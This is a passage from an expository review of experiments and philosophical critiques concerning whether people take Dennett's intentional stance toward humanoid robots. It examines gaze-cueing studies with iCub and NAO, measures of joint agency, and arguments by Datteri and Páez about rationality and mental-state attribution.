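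The 2026 study also recorded participants' EEG, focusing on two waves that follow a sound, N1 and P2. Both tend to be smaller when the listener has caused the sound. The results suggested that the sense of controlling one's own actions depends partly on the motor system's predictions, which affect N1, while vicarious agency depends on later processing, which affects P2. In *I, You, Robot*, Egan, Weber and colleagues (2026) also found distinct patterns in the two waves when different agents produced the tones. Similar judgements about time may therefore result from different brain processes.

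### Acting together

When two people carry a table through a doorway, each may feel that "we" did it, whoever was steering. Researchers call this a sense of joint agency. *When performing actions with robots, attribution of intentionality affects the sense of joint agency* (Navare, Ciardo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people can have it with iCub. The researchers presented the robot to participants either as an intentional agent or as a mechanical artefact, rather than relying on people's existing attitudes.

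In an earlier version of the paper, *Neural markers of self-other integration in joint action*, Navare, Ciardo and colleagues (2023) explain that their behavioural measure was how long the interval between an action and its result seemed to participants. They reasoned that if two partners experience an action as something they did together, the interval should seem similar whichever of them acted. Participants showed this sign of joint agency when the researchers had presented iCub as intentional, but not when they had presented it as a machine.

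The EEG results supported the same conclusion. When participants had met iCub as an intentional agent, their brains responded similarly to the outcomes of its actions and of their own. Navare and colleagues inferred that participants were predicting both sets of outcomes with similar accuracy.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation with a questionnaire, because the researchers changed how participants saw the robot and then measured something else. It fits the project's original idea that people attune to a robot when they regard it as intentional. However, presenting a robot as an agent may also make it more likeable or interesting. People who watch the robot more closely would probably predict its actions better, whether or not they explained those actions in terms of beliefs and desires.

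A follow-up study, *Investigating the role of sensorimotor versus contextual cues in the sense of joint agency* (Navare, Hobbelink and colleagues, 2026), complicates the earlier findings. Participants performed a joint task with another person and with a robot that another person was controlling. They did two sessions with the robot. The researchers told them truthfully in one session that a human controlled it, and falsely in the other that it was pre-programmed.

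What people were told made no apparent difference. In every session, their time estimates and brain responses were similar for their own actions and their partner's. Navare and colleagues concluded that a human pattern of movement may be enough to produce joint agency with a robot, whatever intentions people attribute to it.

The two studies can both be right, because a robot that moves like a machine may need to be introduced as an intentional agent before people feel that they are acting with it, while one with human timing may not. But the second study shows that joint agency is not a reliable sign of the intentional stance, since people can apparently feel it with a robot they believe is following a program. It is also unclear how much the false description changed anyone's stance. The researchers expected that people might attribute less intentionality to the supposedly pre-programmed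 robot, but they did not otherwise try to influence how intentional it seemed.

Another weakness of the 2026 result is that the researchers inferred joint agency from finding no difference between people's own actions and their partner's in any session. An insensitive measure would give the same result. A session with a robot that moved mechanically, in which joint agency should be absent, would have shown whether the measure could detect its absence. In an exploratory analysis of beta activity, the researchers did find signs that people disengaged earlier when their partner was a robot, so the EEG could detect at least some differences between the partners.

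Brain measures and people's own reports may also move in opposite directions. *Agnieszka Wykowska*, the Italian Institute of Technology's page listing her publications, includes a 2026 conference poster by Gao, Woźniak and colleagues. According to its title, a robot's expression of intentionality "enhances sensory attenuation but reduces subjective joint agency". Sensory attenuation is the weakening of the brain's response to the results of an action, which researchers often take as a sign of agency. If that finding holds up, making a robot look more intentional could strengthen the neural sign of acting together while making people feel it less. This may be because a partner with evident intentions seems more responsible for what happens.

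### Answering as the experimenters expect

People who volunteer for an experiment often try to work out what it is about, and some may give the answers they think the researchers want. In the film study, it is easy to guess what result the researchers hoped for. Participants answer questions about whether iCub has motives, meet an iCub that laughs and asks their name, and then answer more questions about its motives. The sociable robot even invites them to fill in the questionnaires. The researchers told Live Science that they had expected the result, though they were "very surprised" by how well the procedure worked.

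Participants may also be answering out of politeness. After a friendly conversation, calling iCub's behaviour a malfunction may feel a little rude, even to someone whose view of the robot has not changed.

The simplest version of this objection does not fit all the data. If people were just following hints in the procedure, those who heard iCub talk about its calibration should have given more mechanistic answers afterwards. Their scores started at about 43, which left plenty of room for a drop, but they barely changed. The students who learned in a lecture that iCub is only a machine should also have scored lower afterwards, but they scored higher. A narrower version of the objection could still hold, because a charming robot may put more pressure on people than a beeping one or a lecturer does.

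Experimenters can influence people's perceptions as well as their answers. In *Can I get your (robot) attention?*, Ghiglino, De Tommaso and colleagues showed 79 people two behaviours of a humanoid robot under two sets of instructions. They concluded that people's sensitivity to humanlike behaviour depended more on their expectations than on what they saw. If so, someone who hears that iCub is intentional may sincerely come to see it that way. That would be a real change of stance, even though the experimenters' suggestion caused it.

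Participants are less likely to skew measures such as estimated intervals and brain responses toward the result the researchers wanted, because few would know what that result was or how to produce it. The InStance Test is still open to this bias, however, and the studies of agency suggest that these other measures may not capture the intentional stance.

To reduce the influence of guessing, a different experimenter could give people the second half of the test a week later, as part of an apparently unrelated study. This would also show whether the effect lasts. The researchers could also describe the film session to people who had never met iCub and ask them to answer the test as they thought a participant would. If these people predicted a rise of about 12 points after the sociable robot and no rise after the mechanical one, guesswork could explain the original result. If they instead predicted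 a fall after the mechanical robot, perhaps because it talked about calibration, the real participants were probably doing something other than meeting expectations.

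## Following and meeting iCub's gaze

When someone glances to one side, other people's attention tends to follow within a fraction of a second. This shift is too fast to fake easily, and researchers can measure it without asking participants anything about minds. The InStance project expected people to follow iCub's glance more readily if they regard the robot as an agent than if they regard it as a moving machine. The group has also studied eye contact, since a robot that looks straight at someone may seem to be addressing them.

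### How a gaze-cueing trial works

Psychologists measure gaze following with a task called gaze cueing. In the group's version, iCub sits between two screens, facing the participant. A trial runs as follows:

1. iCub opens its eyes and looks at the participant or, in some conditions, down at the table.
2. It turns its head and eyes toward the left or right screen.
3. Half a second or a second after the head starts to move, the letter T or V appears on one of the screens for 200 milliseconds.
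4. The participant, who has to keep looking at the robot's face throughout, presses one button for T and another for V as quickly as possible.

A trial is valid if the letter appears on the screen that iCub is looking at, and invalid if it appears on the other one. In most of these experiments, half the trials are valid, so the robot's gaze gives no clue to where the letter will be and participants gain nothing by following it. If their attention follows it anyway, they will identify letters faster on the screen iCub is looking at. The gaze-cueing effect measures this advantage:

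gaze-cueing effect = mean response time on invalid trials − mean response time on valid trials

In an invented example, someone takes 480 and 500 milliseconds on two valid trials and 495 and 525 on two invalid ones. The means are 490 and 510, so the gaze-cueing effect is 20 milliseconds. An effect of zero would mean that the robot's gaze made no difference, and a negative effect would mean that attention went to the opposite side. Real effects are small compared with how much a person's response times vary from trial to trial, so each participant has to complete many trials.

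In their 2012 study, Wiese and colleagues included trials in which the face kept looking straight ahead. People responded even more slowly on these than on invalid trials. The researchers suggested that a direct gaze holds attention, and that people had no eye movement to warn them that the letter was about to appear. They therefore compared invalid trials directly with valid ones instead of using the straight-ahead trials as a baseline.

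### The same faces with different descriptions

Wiese and colleagues used photographs on a computer screen instead of a physical robot. The photographs showed a woman and EDDIE, a humanoid robot from the Technical University of Munich, with their irises and pupils edited to sit further left or right. In the first experiment, the 23 people analysed knew only that they would see a human and a robot. The gaze-cueing effect was 14 milliseconds for the woman and 5 milliseconds for the robot, a significant difference (F(1,22) = 14.1, p < 0.002).

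People may simply find human eyes easier to read than a robot's. To rule this out, the researchers showed the same pictures to two new groups and changed only the description. They told 23 people that a human controlled the robot's eyes and another 24 that the woman was a humanlike mannequin.

| What participants believed they were seeing | Effect for the woman's face | Effect for the robot's face |
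|---|---|---|
| A human and a robot | 14 ms | 5 ms |
| A human, and a robot whose eyes a human controlled | 14 ms | 15 ms |
| A mannequin and a robot | 4 ms | 4 ms |

The effect was about 10 milliseconds larger when the description led participants to believe that a human controlled the eyes (F(1,45) = 11.1, p < 0.003), but the face made no difference. The F value implies a partial eta squared of about 0.20, which means that the description accounted for about 20% of the relevant variation, compared with 0.39 in the first experiment. The paper gives the value as 0.02, which must be a misprint.

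People who thought they were looking at a mannequin and a robot responded slightly faster overall than the group who believed there was a human controller, so their response times don't suggest that they found the task duller. A third experiment, in which people reported where the letter was instead of which letter it was, produced the same pattern. According to the review *Embodied artificial agents for understanding human social cognition*, a follow-up EEG study found that beliefs about the gazer also affected a brain response to the letter at 100 to 140 milliseconds, well before anyone could press a key.

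Wiese and colleagues concluded that gaze following has two components. A reflex shifts attention a little toward wherever a face looks, which explains the 4 or 5 milliseconds that remained even for a mannequin. Believing that the gaze comes from a mind then strengthens the shift.

This is good evidence that beliefs influence gaze following, but weaker evidence about the intentional stance toward robots. Participants in the second group who followed the robot's eyes may have been following the person who supposedly controlled the eyes. The researchers called the stance "likely" or "unlikely" based on their instructions and did not ask anyone to explain the gaze. They also had no condition in which participants regarded the robot itself as a rational agent, as Dennett's chess player regards a computer.

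### Eye contact with iCub

In *On the role of eye contact in gaze cueing*, Kompatsiari, Ciardo and colleagues (2018) replaced the photographs with iCub, seated 125 centimetres from the participant. Before turning to a screen, the robot either found the participant's eyes with its cameras and looked into them or looked down at the table. Its head had to turn equally far in both conditions. Each of the two experiments had 33 participants after exclusions.

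In the first, half the trials were valid and the letter appeared one second after iCub began to turn. In the second, the letter appeared after half a second and only a quarter of the trials were valid. Following the robot's gaze was now a poor strategy, because the letter usually appeared on the screen iCub was not looking at.

| Experiment | Effect after eye contact (95% interval) | Effect after looking down (95% interval) |
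|---|---|---|
| Half the trials valid, 1-second delay | 29.5 ms (15.2 to 43.8) | 6.2 ms (−9.8 to 22.1) |
| A quarter valid, half-second delay | −4.7 ms (−15.4 to 6.0) | 9.2 ms (1.2 to 17.2) |

Eye contact increased gaze following in the first experiment and apparently removed it in the second. Kompatsiari and colleagues proposed that eye contact engages people and makes them exert more control over their attention. This control prolongs the reflex to follow iCub's gaze when following does no harm, and suppresses it when following would mislead them. Without eye contact, the reflex fades on its own, so it is still visible after half a second but has faded after a full second.

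The explanation fits the results, but that is easier because it allows eye contact to push the effect in either direction. Between the first and second experiments, the researchers also changed the proportion of valid trials and the delay, and shortened the eye contact from about two seconds to one. Any of these changes might have contributed to the reversal. An experiment that changed only the proportion of valid trials would show whether people were adapting their strategy.

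A simpler possibility is that eye contact keeps people watching the robot. In their 2024 paper on replication, Marchesi and colleagues report that participants in another study by the same group looked at iCub's face longer when it made eye contact. Someone watching the head closely will notice sooner that it has turned. That could strengthen the reflex in the first experiment and, in the second, help people use the turn as a sign that the letter would probably appear on the other side. People could respond in these ways without thinking that iCub wants to show them something.

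The participants also rated how engaged they felt with the robot, from 1 to 10. They gave higher ratings to eye contact in both experiments (7.1 against 5.8 in the first, 6.1 against 5.7 in the second), although its effect on gaze following reversed between the two. People who felt more engaged did not show larger gaze-cueing effects. With 33 people per experiment, a modest correlation could have gone unnoticed, but the reversal alone shows that feeling engaged with iCub is distinct from following its gaze. Neither experiment measured whether participants took the intentional stance.

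The first experiment's design has since produced a less dramatic result. Marchesi and colleagues compared 32 people who had done a later version of it in Italy with 35 who did it in Singapore. Subtracting the published averages gives these effects:

| Sample | Effect after eye contact | Effect after looking down |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 14.2 ms | 5.0 ms |
| Singapore | 17.0 ms | 10.6 ms |

Eye contact again increased gaze following (p = 0.002), and the two countries did not differ significantly. But the effect after eye contact was only about half as large as in 2018. With both samples combined, people also followed iCub's gaze significantly when it had looked down first (p = 0.004). The 2018 experiment had found no significant effect in that condition, but its interval reached 22 milliseconds, so it did not rule out a small one. Together, the results better support the conclusion that eye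 contact strengthens gaze following than that it is necessary for it.

The robot's physical presence also seems to matter. Marchesi and colleagues note that in the group's studies with iCub on a computer screen, people followed its gaze whether or not it had first looked at them.

### Hundreds of glances

A gaze-cueing experiment needs many trials, but a robot that looks left or right hundreds of times may come to seem less like an agent. Abubshait and Wykowska (2020) tested this in *Repetitive Robot Behavior Impacts Perception of Intentionality and Gaze-Related Attentional Orienting* by giving three groups 96, 176 or 256 trials with iCub. Participants completed half of the InStance Test before the task and half after. The robot always made eye contact before turning, and half the trials were valid.

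| Trials | InStance score before | InStance score after | Change | Gaze-cueing effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 42.0 | 47.7 | +5.7 | 7.7 ms |
| 176 | 31.8 | 37.6 | +5.8 | 12.6 ms |
| 256 | 39.8 | 40.6 | +0.8 | 15.3 ms |

(The paper gives the scores on a scale from 0 to 10; they are multiplied by ten here to match the other studies.)

People gave more mentalistic explanations after the two shorter sessions but not after the longest, while the gaze-cueing effect grew with the number of trials. Abubshait and Wykowska saw a trade-off, since the repetition needed to measure gaze following may make people less inclined to take the intentional stance. They suggested that people lose the motivation to work out why a robot does things once it has become predictable.

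The two measures appear to move in opposite directions, which would be interesting, but the result is uncertain. The first COVID-19 lockdown stopped the study at 27 of a planned 63 people, and the researchers excluded one of those 27. With about nine people per group, the 4.9-point difference between the shortest and longest sessions has a standard error of about 6 points, so it could easily be chance. The 7.6-millisecond difference in gaze cueing has a standard error of about 5 milliseconds.

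Abubshait and Wykowska used Bayesian statistics to compensate for the small sample. Bayesian methods combine new data with prior expectations, so they can help when earlier research provides good ones. But the researchers deliberately chose vague expectations, which added almost no information. They estimated a 30% chance that the shortest and longest sessions truly differed in InStance change, and a 60% chance that they differed in gaze cueing. They based these figures on how far the estimated ranges overlap, which is not the same as the probability of a difference. Even if the figures were correct, they would be weak evidence of a difference.

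The table also doesn't show a steady decline in the intentional stance. Scores rose equally after 96 and 176 trials, so any drop came only in the longest session. Extra trials make an average more precise without making it larger, though the researchers present the larger gaze-cueing effect as a reason to run more trials. If the effect really grew, something about the participants must have changed during the session, such as how tired they were or how well they had learned the task.

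The study is also one of the few to compare InStance scores directly with gaze following. If both reflect the intentional stance, people with higher scores before the task should follow iCub's gaze more. Each extra ten points on the 100-point scale was associated with a gaze-cueing effect about 1.3 milliseconds larger in the shortest session and about 1.7 milliseconds smaller in the longest. The 90% intervals for the first figure and for the difference between the two sessions both include zero, so the data don't show a relationship in either direction.

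### Gaze following after a shared experience

In *Adopting the Intentional Stance Affects Social Attention*, Marchesi, Kompatsiari and colleagues (2025) tested for a link between the stance and gaze following more directly, by first changing how people saw iCub. They gave participants a shared experience with the robot before a gaze-cueing task in which iCub either met or avoided the participants' eyes before looking aside. People followed its gaze in both cases, according to the abstract of the preprint, *Adopting the intentional stance interferes with social attention*.

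The researchers contrasted this with their previous studies, in which the gaze-cueing effect had appeared only after mutual gaze. They suggested that people who see iCub as an intentional agent may interpret both mutual and averted gaze as intentional, and therefore as communicative, much as they would if a person met or avoided their eyes.

The abstract mentions no control group that did the gaze task without the shared experience, and it contrasts the results with those of earlier experiments. Such a comparison is risky even when the procedures match, because the participants differ and the size of the effect varies between samples. For example, the effect after eye contact was 29.5 milliseconds in the 2018 experiment but 14.2 milliseconds in the later Italian sample, although neither group had the shared experience.

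The earlier results are also less clear-cut than the contrast requires. In the combined Italian and Singaporean data, people followed iCub's gaze after it had looked down, although nobody had shared an experience with it. Gaze following both with and without eye contact is therefore not a sign of the intentional stance. A new finding would be that a shared experience made the two effects equal, or at least reduced the advantage of eye contact. To show this, the researchers would need to compare that advantage in people with and without the shared experience, preferably assigned at random.

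Even if such a comparison found a difference, familiarity alone could explain it. People who have just spent time with iCub may be more interested in it or more used to watching it, and so may notice its head movements however it behaved beforehand. To test this, some participants could spend the same time with the mechanical version of iCub that the group used in its film study. If they also followed both kinds of look, familiarity would be enough to explain the result.

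Researchers could test the idea that avoided gaze became communicative by asking participants, after single trials, whether iCub had meant to show them something. Caruana (2025) studied such impressions directly in *The temporal context of eye contact influences perceptions of communicative intent* and found that they depend on when the eye contact happens. If people who had shared an experience with iCub followed its avoided gaze but denied that it was trying to show them anything, that would count against the researchers' interpretation. There is some reason to expect this result, because a person who pointedly avoids my eyes and then looks at a screen is probably not inviting me to look too. I may still look because I am curious what caught their attention.

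The word "interferes" in the preprint's title became "affects" in the published one, which suits the finding better. People followed the robot's gaze in more situations than the researchers expected, so their social attention had hardly broken down. At most, the shared experience interfered with the distinction people otherwise make between a robot that has looked at them and one that has not.

### A robot that cannot see the screen

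Researchers in Sweden studied the question by changing what a robot could see. In *Can the robot “see” what I see?*, Morillo-Mendez, Stower and colleagues (2023) seated participants opposite NAO, a small humanoid whose eyes don't move, so it has to turn its whole head to look at something. In half the blocks of trials, barriers stood between the robot and the two screens. Participants could still see the letters on the screens, but NAO apparently could not.

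The researchers registered their methods in advance and analysed data from 46 people. The letter appeared 270 milliseconds after NAO began to turn its head. The median gaze-cueing effect was 13 milliseconds with a clear view and 9 milliseconds with the barriers. In statistical models that better account for the uneven spread of response times, the effects were about 17 and 9 milliseconds. The difference between the two conditions was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045 in a conventional analysis of variance).

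Morillo-Mendez and colleagues concluded that robotic gaze following depends on attributing mental states, and took this as support for the view that people adopt the intentional stance toward robots. The result does come from an independent laboratory with a different robot, and the participants needed no story about a hidden human. But seeing is an awkward test case, because people also say that machines see in a purely mechanical sense. A shop owner who knows that a security camera can't see through a shelf uses the design stance to predict that nothing behind the shelf will appear in the recording. Someone who regards NAO as a camera on a motorised neck would understand what the barriers do just as well as someone who believes it is curious about the letters.

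The barriers might also have affected attention directly, for example by making it harder to shift from the robot to the screen. Morillo-Mendez and colleagues cite earlier work that counts against this explanation, in which blocking the line of sight weakened the effect of gaze but not of arrows. However, they did not test arrows with their own barriers.

When something blocks a human gazer's view of the target, some researchers find weaker gaze cueing, some find none, and some find as much as before. Geoff Cole and colleagues try to reconcile these results by proposing that people learn a routine for following gaze, which then runs automatically, and that beliefs about what the gazer can see matter mainly when the direction of gaze is ambiguous. NAO's eyes are fixed, so the direction of its gaze might be ambiguous, which would explain why the barriers mattered. iCub can move its eyes as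 well as its head, so the same barriers might affect people's responses to it less.

### Playing Chicken under iCub's gaze

A game of strategy requires players to think about what their opponent will do next, which following a glance does not. Belkaid, Kompatsiari and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual gaze with a robot affects human neural activity*, had 40 people play Chicken against iCub while EEG recorded their brain activity. In this game, two players drive simulated cars straight at each other, and each chooses whether to yield or keep going. If both keep going, they crash. A player should therefore yield if they expect the opponent to keep going, and keep going if they expect the opponent to yield.

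In *Mutual gaze with a robot influences social decision-making* (Kompatsiari, 2022), participants had to look at iCub before each choice, and the robot either met their eyes or looked away. Its gaze was unrelated to its next move. The robot met the eyes of one group in 70% of the rounds and looked away from the other group in 70%.

People took longer to choose when iCub looked at them. To find out why, the researchers fitted a drift diffusion model, in which evidence builds up gradually until it reaches a threshold and the person decides. A decision can be slow because evidence builds up slowly, because the threshold is high, or because of a delay before or after the decision, such as the time to press a key. In the fitted model, the slower choices came from a higher threshold, so people seemed to want more evidence before choosing.

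IIT's *When humans play with a humanoid robot, they delay their decisions* suggests that people may have either thought more about what iCub would choose or had to work harder to ignore its distracting stare. Only the first explanation would suggest that the robot's gaze made people treat it more as an agent with plans. A higher threshold fits that explanation reasonably well, since someone who is thinking about an opponent may become more cautious. If the gaze was merely distracting, evidence might build up more slowly instead.

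Kompatsiari favoured distraction as the explanation because of the EEG results. Activity in the alpha band, a rhythm of roughly 8 to 12 cycles per second, was more synchronised during mutual gaze, which she took as a sign that people were suppressing the robot's gaze. But *Robot's Social Gaze Affects Conflict Resolution but not Conflict Adaptations* reports nearly the opposite conclusion from another of the group's EEG studies. In that study's attention task with iCub, alpha activity suggested that people suppressed irrelevant information less after mutual gaze. Both conclusions could be right because the tasks differed, but alpha activity alone doesn't show how people interpreted the robot's gaze.

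The participants' choices are more informative about the intentional stance. Belkaid and colleagues found that people reasoned about iCub's actions in both conditions, so eye contact does not explain why they treated the robot as an opponent whose moves they needed to predict. Eye contact may have affected how they used their predictions, because participants who mostly experienced averted gaze were more likely to adopt a self-oriented strategy. The brain activity of this group was also more sensitive to the outcome of each round.

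According to IIT's announcement, the robot's gaze "hijacks" social mechanisms in the brain, so that people respond to iCub as if it were a social agent. The experiment compared a robot that looked at people with one that looked away, so it does not show how much of the delay depended on the robot being social. Two lamps that turned to shine on the player might also have slowed the decision. Adding a condition with such lamps would help separate the effect of being looked at from the effect of having something conspicuous point at one's face.

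Other findings suggest that a robot's eye contact does have some social effect. *Robot's Social Gaze* describes an experiment by Schellen and colleagues in which people could give iCub honest or deceptive feedback. They chose deception less often after a round in which the robot had responded by looking them in the eye. This is more relevant to the intentional stance than a delay is, because deceiving someone normally means trying to give them a false belief. However, the participants may have seen the "deceptive" option as just another move in a game and still felt uncomfortable choosing it under the robot's gaze.

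NAO's eye contact seems to arouse people only when the robot is looking at them. In *Spectator to a Meeting of Minds*, direct eye contact with the robot increased people's skin conductance, a measure of arousal based on sweating. Watching two humans make eye contact also increased it, but watching another person make eye contact with NAO did not. Observers' smiling muscles still became more active when they watched NAO and the other person, and their frowning muscles became less active. They may have been responding to the robot as a social partner, but people also smile at things they find amusing or cute.

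### What arrows can do

A gaze-cueing effect with iCub is not by itself evidence that people have attributed a mind to the robot. An arrow in the middle of a screen also shifts attention to the side it points to, and people don't think an arrow has a mind. Morillo-Mendez and colleagues accordingly caution that a robot doesn't count as a social agent merely because people follow its gaze. Infants as young as three months attend sooner to an object when a face looks toward it, as Wiese and colleagues note, long before they can pass a false-belief test.

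When the target usually appears on the opposite side, people can learn to turn their attention away from where an arrow or even an extended tongue points, but they still tend to follow a pair of eyes. This makes gaze special as a stimulus, but it also makes gaze following look more like a reflex and less like a judgement about the gazer.

When only people's beliefs change and what they see stays the same, a change in gaze following is more informative than its presence. Wiese and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with an ambiguous drawing that people could see as either a car or a face wearing a hat. The drawing shifted their attention only if they believed it was a face. But a person can see a face in a drawing without attributing beliefs or desires to it. The experiment with the woman and EDDIE went further, because everyone saw a face and the descriptions differed in whether a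 human mind was behind it.

Even there, participants might have followed the human-controlled eyes because they expected a person's choices to be more informative than a machine's. Researchers could test this with arrows, telling one group that a person in the next room chooses where each arrow points and another group that a computer chooses at random. If the first group followed the arrows more, the belief in a human controller would be changing how useful a cue seems, and the face would matter little. If the description made no difference, the 10 extra milliseconds would more likely reflect something particular to eyes that seem to belong to a mind.

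Where an agent is looking is a separate question from what it is looking at and why. People can judge the direction from the angle of the head, as they could with a desk lamp. The other two questions concern what the agent sees and wants, and here people seem to treat robots differently from humans, as the slower responses to robots in *Human but not robotic gaze facilitates action prediction* suggest. Young children may do the same. In *Preschoolers attribute preferences in response to human but not robot gaze*, Manzi (2026) found that preschool children took a person's gaze as a sign of what the person liked but did not do so for a robot. A child could therefore look wherever a robot looks without concluding that it wants anything there.

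## Whether the test captures Dennett's intentional stance

Gaze experiments need some other measure to show which stance people have taken, and the Genoa group's most direct one is the InStance Test. Datteri, a philosopher of science at the University of Milano-Bicocca, argues that tests of this kind detect only half of the intentional stance. His argument has three premises:

1. Taking the intentional stance toward a robot means ascribing beliefs and desires to it and also assuming that it will act rationally on them.
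2. People can do either of these things without the other.
3. Experiments on the intentional stance toward robots, including those that use the InStance Test, have investigated only whether people ascribe mental states.

He concludes that these experiments show people ascribing mental states to robots, which falls short of showing that they adopt the intentional stance.

The first premise comes directly from Dennett's account of the stance, so the argument depends mostly on the second. If everyone who ascribed a desire to a robot also expected it to act sensibly on that desire, a question about desires would be enough to detect both the ascription and the expectation.

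### Rationality without desires, and desires without rationality

People can say that a thermostat has the goal of keeping a room within a certain temperature range, and that it does this well, without supposing that it wants warmth. Datteri connects this way of thinking with "rational analysis", a method that the psychologist John Anderson set out in 1991. The researcher specifies a system's goal, describes its environment, makes minimal assumptions about its computing limits, and works out the best behaviour under those conditions. Anderson applied the method to human memory, whose goal is to retrieve the information a person needs. This let him predict what memory would do without making claims about the mental processes involved. An observer could predict a robot's behaviour in the same way, by assuming that it is well adapted to its task.

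Conversely, an observer might think that a robot vacuum cleaner wants to recharge and believes its dock is in the kitchen, but expect it to do something silly. The observer might also predict the cleaner's behaviour from its mental states by a fixed rule: if it wants to recharge and believes the dock is in a certain room, it turns toward that room. Applying this rule doesn't require considering what would be sensible. Such a rule could even be fallacious. Suppose a robot believes that if today is Friday, it is laundry day, and that today is laundry day. An observer who knows that the robot infers the first part of a conditional from the second will predict that it concludes today is Friday, while an observer who assumes that it reasons well will not.

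Datteri tentatively calls this a "mentalistic design stance", in which people see the robot as having beliefs and desires that work like parts of a machine. He thinks ordinary people may well take this stance, since they know robots are designed, but he leaves the question to experiments.

The rule and the assumption of rationality give the same prediction as long as nothing unexpected happens. If someone shuts the kitchen door, an observer who relies on the rule expects the cleaner to drive at the door, while one who assumes rationality expects it to try the other entrance, if it knows of one. The first observer could add rules for closed doors, blocked hallways, and so on, but a long enough list would amount to saying that the cleaner does whatever will get it to its dock. The two ways of thinking therefore differ mainly in what people predict in new situations, and a test meant to separate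 them has to include such situations.

Such a test also has to make clear what the robot knows and wants. Datteri points out that a robot cleaner that turns away from the kitchen seems irrational only until the observer supposes it believes there is a more powerful dock in the dining room. Anyone can keep assuming the robot is rational by adding beliefs in this way.

Datteri is concerned with how people decide what to do around robots. A pedestrian may think that a driverless car wants to avoid hurting people, but her decision to step into the road depends on whether she also expects the car to act on that wish. He accepts that seeing a robot as rational may matter less for quick reactions such as gaze following.

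### What the mentalistic sentences assume

The InStance Test calls its two kinds of sentence "mentalistic" and "mechanistic", which suggests that no explanation can be both. Datteri disputes this, because philosophers of science have written at length about mental mechanisms. A participant who thinks iCub was trying to cheat at cards may still see it as a mechanism in which a desire to win makes the robot lean. The InStance score cannot show whether that participant regards the lean as a sensible choice or as the output of a fixed rule.

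But some of the mentalistic sentences do seem to assume that iCub is rational. Looking at an opponent's cards is a good way to win, and doing it while he is distracted is a good way to avoid being caught. The wish to cheat explains why iCub leans over only because a competent cheat would lean over at that moment. Datteri himself says that when people explain behaviour from the intentional stance, the assumption of rationality guides which beliefs and desires they choose. It would be odd to choose the cheating sentence while thinking that iCub's actions make no sense given its aims.

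Other sentences assume much less. "iCub likes round objects" explains the robot's gaze by a preference rather than a plan, so the stories probably differ in how much rationality their mentalistic sentences presuppose. Researchers could ask people to rate this, much as the 14 philosophy graduates rated how mentalistic the sentences were. They could then check whether a friendly encounter with iCub raises scores as much on the stories about plans as on those about likes and feelings.

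### What the experimenters could reply

Marchesi and colleagues could answer that in 2019 they aimed only to contrast mentalistic with mechanistic explanations. They considered only explicit mental states that are about something, such as a belief or desire that something is the case. This is a fair defence of the questionnaire but a weaker defence of their conclusion. They quoted Dennett's procedure, which includes deciding to treat the object as a rational agent, and then concluded that people sometimes adopt the intentional stance toward humanoid robots. A safer conclusion would have been that people sometimes explain iCub's behaviour by referring to mental states.

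They could also point out that Dennett never defined rationality. Datteri notes that when Dennett raised the question of what it is, he answered "I don't say", specifying only that it is neither logical consistency nor believing everything that follows from one's beliefs. It seems unfair to criticise experimenters for not measuring something Dennett left open. But Datteri argues that without a definition, the intentional stance gives only vague predictions, and two people who both take it may expect different things. He therefore wants psychologists to supply a precise definition, even a narrow one. This would make rationality measurable, though the definition might not capture quite what Dennett meant.

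### A circle that jumps for a reason

Datteri uses research on infants as a model. In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995), Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues showed one group of infants an animation of a small circle repeatedly jumping over an obstacle to reach a large one. A second group saw the same jump, but the obstacle was not between the circles, so the jump served no purpose. Once the infants were used to the scene, the researchers removed the obstacle. The small circle then either jumped as before or went straight to the large one.

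Infants who had seen the circle jump over the obstacle looked longer at the jump than at the straight path. Psychologists treat longer looking as a sign of surprise. If these infants had learned only how the circle moved, the jump should have surprised them less, because they had been watching it all along. They seem to have expected the circle to take the shortest available path to its goal, which is the narrow sense of rationality that the experiment tests.

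The same idea would work with iCub and adults. Participants could watch the robot reach around a barrier for a ball several times, then predict how it would reach once the barrier was gone. Those who think it replays a stored movement should expect the same curved path, while those who think it reaches as efficiently as it can should expect a straight one.

Datteri takes the infant study to test for both halves of the intentional stance, as the study's title suggests. But Csibra and Gergely, who co-wrote the study, later argued in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) that infants need only relate an action to a goal and to the physical obstacles in its way. They compare two answers to why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" mentions only the outcome, whereas "It wanted to be on the other side" attributes a desire to the chicken before it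 crosses. They think that infants begin with explanations of the first kind, though they acknowledge that their data cannot rule out the second.

If they are right, the experiment supports Datteri's second premise, because the infants expect efficient action without ascribing desires. But it is a poor model for a complete test, because it measures only the half that he finds missing from the InStance Test. Adults who predicted a straight reach from iCub might also be thinking only of the ball and the missing barrier. Csibra and Gergely add that this simpler way of thinking fails when someone acts on a false belief, because the action can then make sense only in light of what the person believes. A test of both halves therefore needs a robot with a false belief and a new obstacle.

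### Páez's case against any general account

In *Robot Mindreading and the Problem of Trust*, Páez (2020) rejects the intentional stance as a general account of how people understand robots. Drawing on the philosophers Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich, he argues that people don't need to assume rationality even to understand one another. If someone knowingly does something bad for himself, we explain it by saying he wanted to do it, even though the desire fits no rational pattern. If he misjudges a probability because of a common bias, anyone who knows the bias can predict his mistake. Páez thinks it is no safer to assume rationality in robots, because systems that learn from data pick up the biases of the people who train them.

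He also cites deception, which he says would not count as rational on any definition with an ethical component. This example is weaker, since Dennett's definition has no such component. A chess computer that sets a trap is rational by Dennett's standard, and so is a robot that cheats at cards while nobody is looking. Even Jones is partly predictable from the intentional stance, because once we know he wants a cigarette, we can expect him to go where he believes the cigarettes are. Dennett also allowed observers to assume less rationality as they learned more about a system. The biases are harder for Dennett to accommodate, because an observer who predicts a specific error from knowledge of a specific bias is no longer working out what Jones ought to think.

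Páez concludes that people use many methods to understand behaviour, depending on their purpose, stereotypes and situation. He also concludes that researchers should study particular robots with particular users instead of applying one global theory. The InStance Test partly meets this standard, since it concerns a single robot. But a single average over card games, tools and round objects hides the variety that he thinks matters.

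He also calls the evidence that people read robots' minds "unimpressive", but his summary of it is not entirely reliable. He says that mentalizing regions in Krach's brain scans did not respond to artificial partners, however human the partners looked. Krach's team reported that activity in these regions rose as the partners became more humanlike.

### What a mentalistic answer commits a person to

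A participant may assume that iCub is rational without believing that it has a mind. Thellman and Ziemke (2019), in *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots*, complain that researchers often confuse four questions: whether robots have minds, whether people think they do, which mental states people ascribe to them, and whether ascribing these states helps people predict what robots will do. They regard the last as the central question about the intentional stance.

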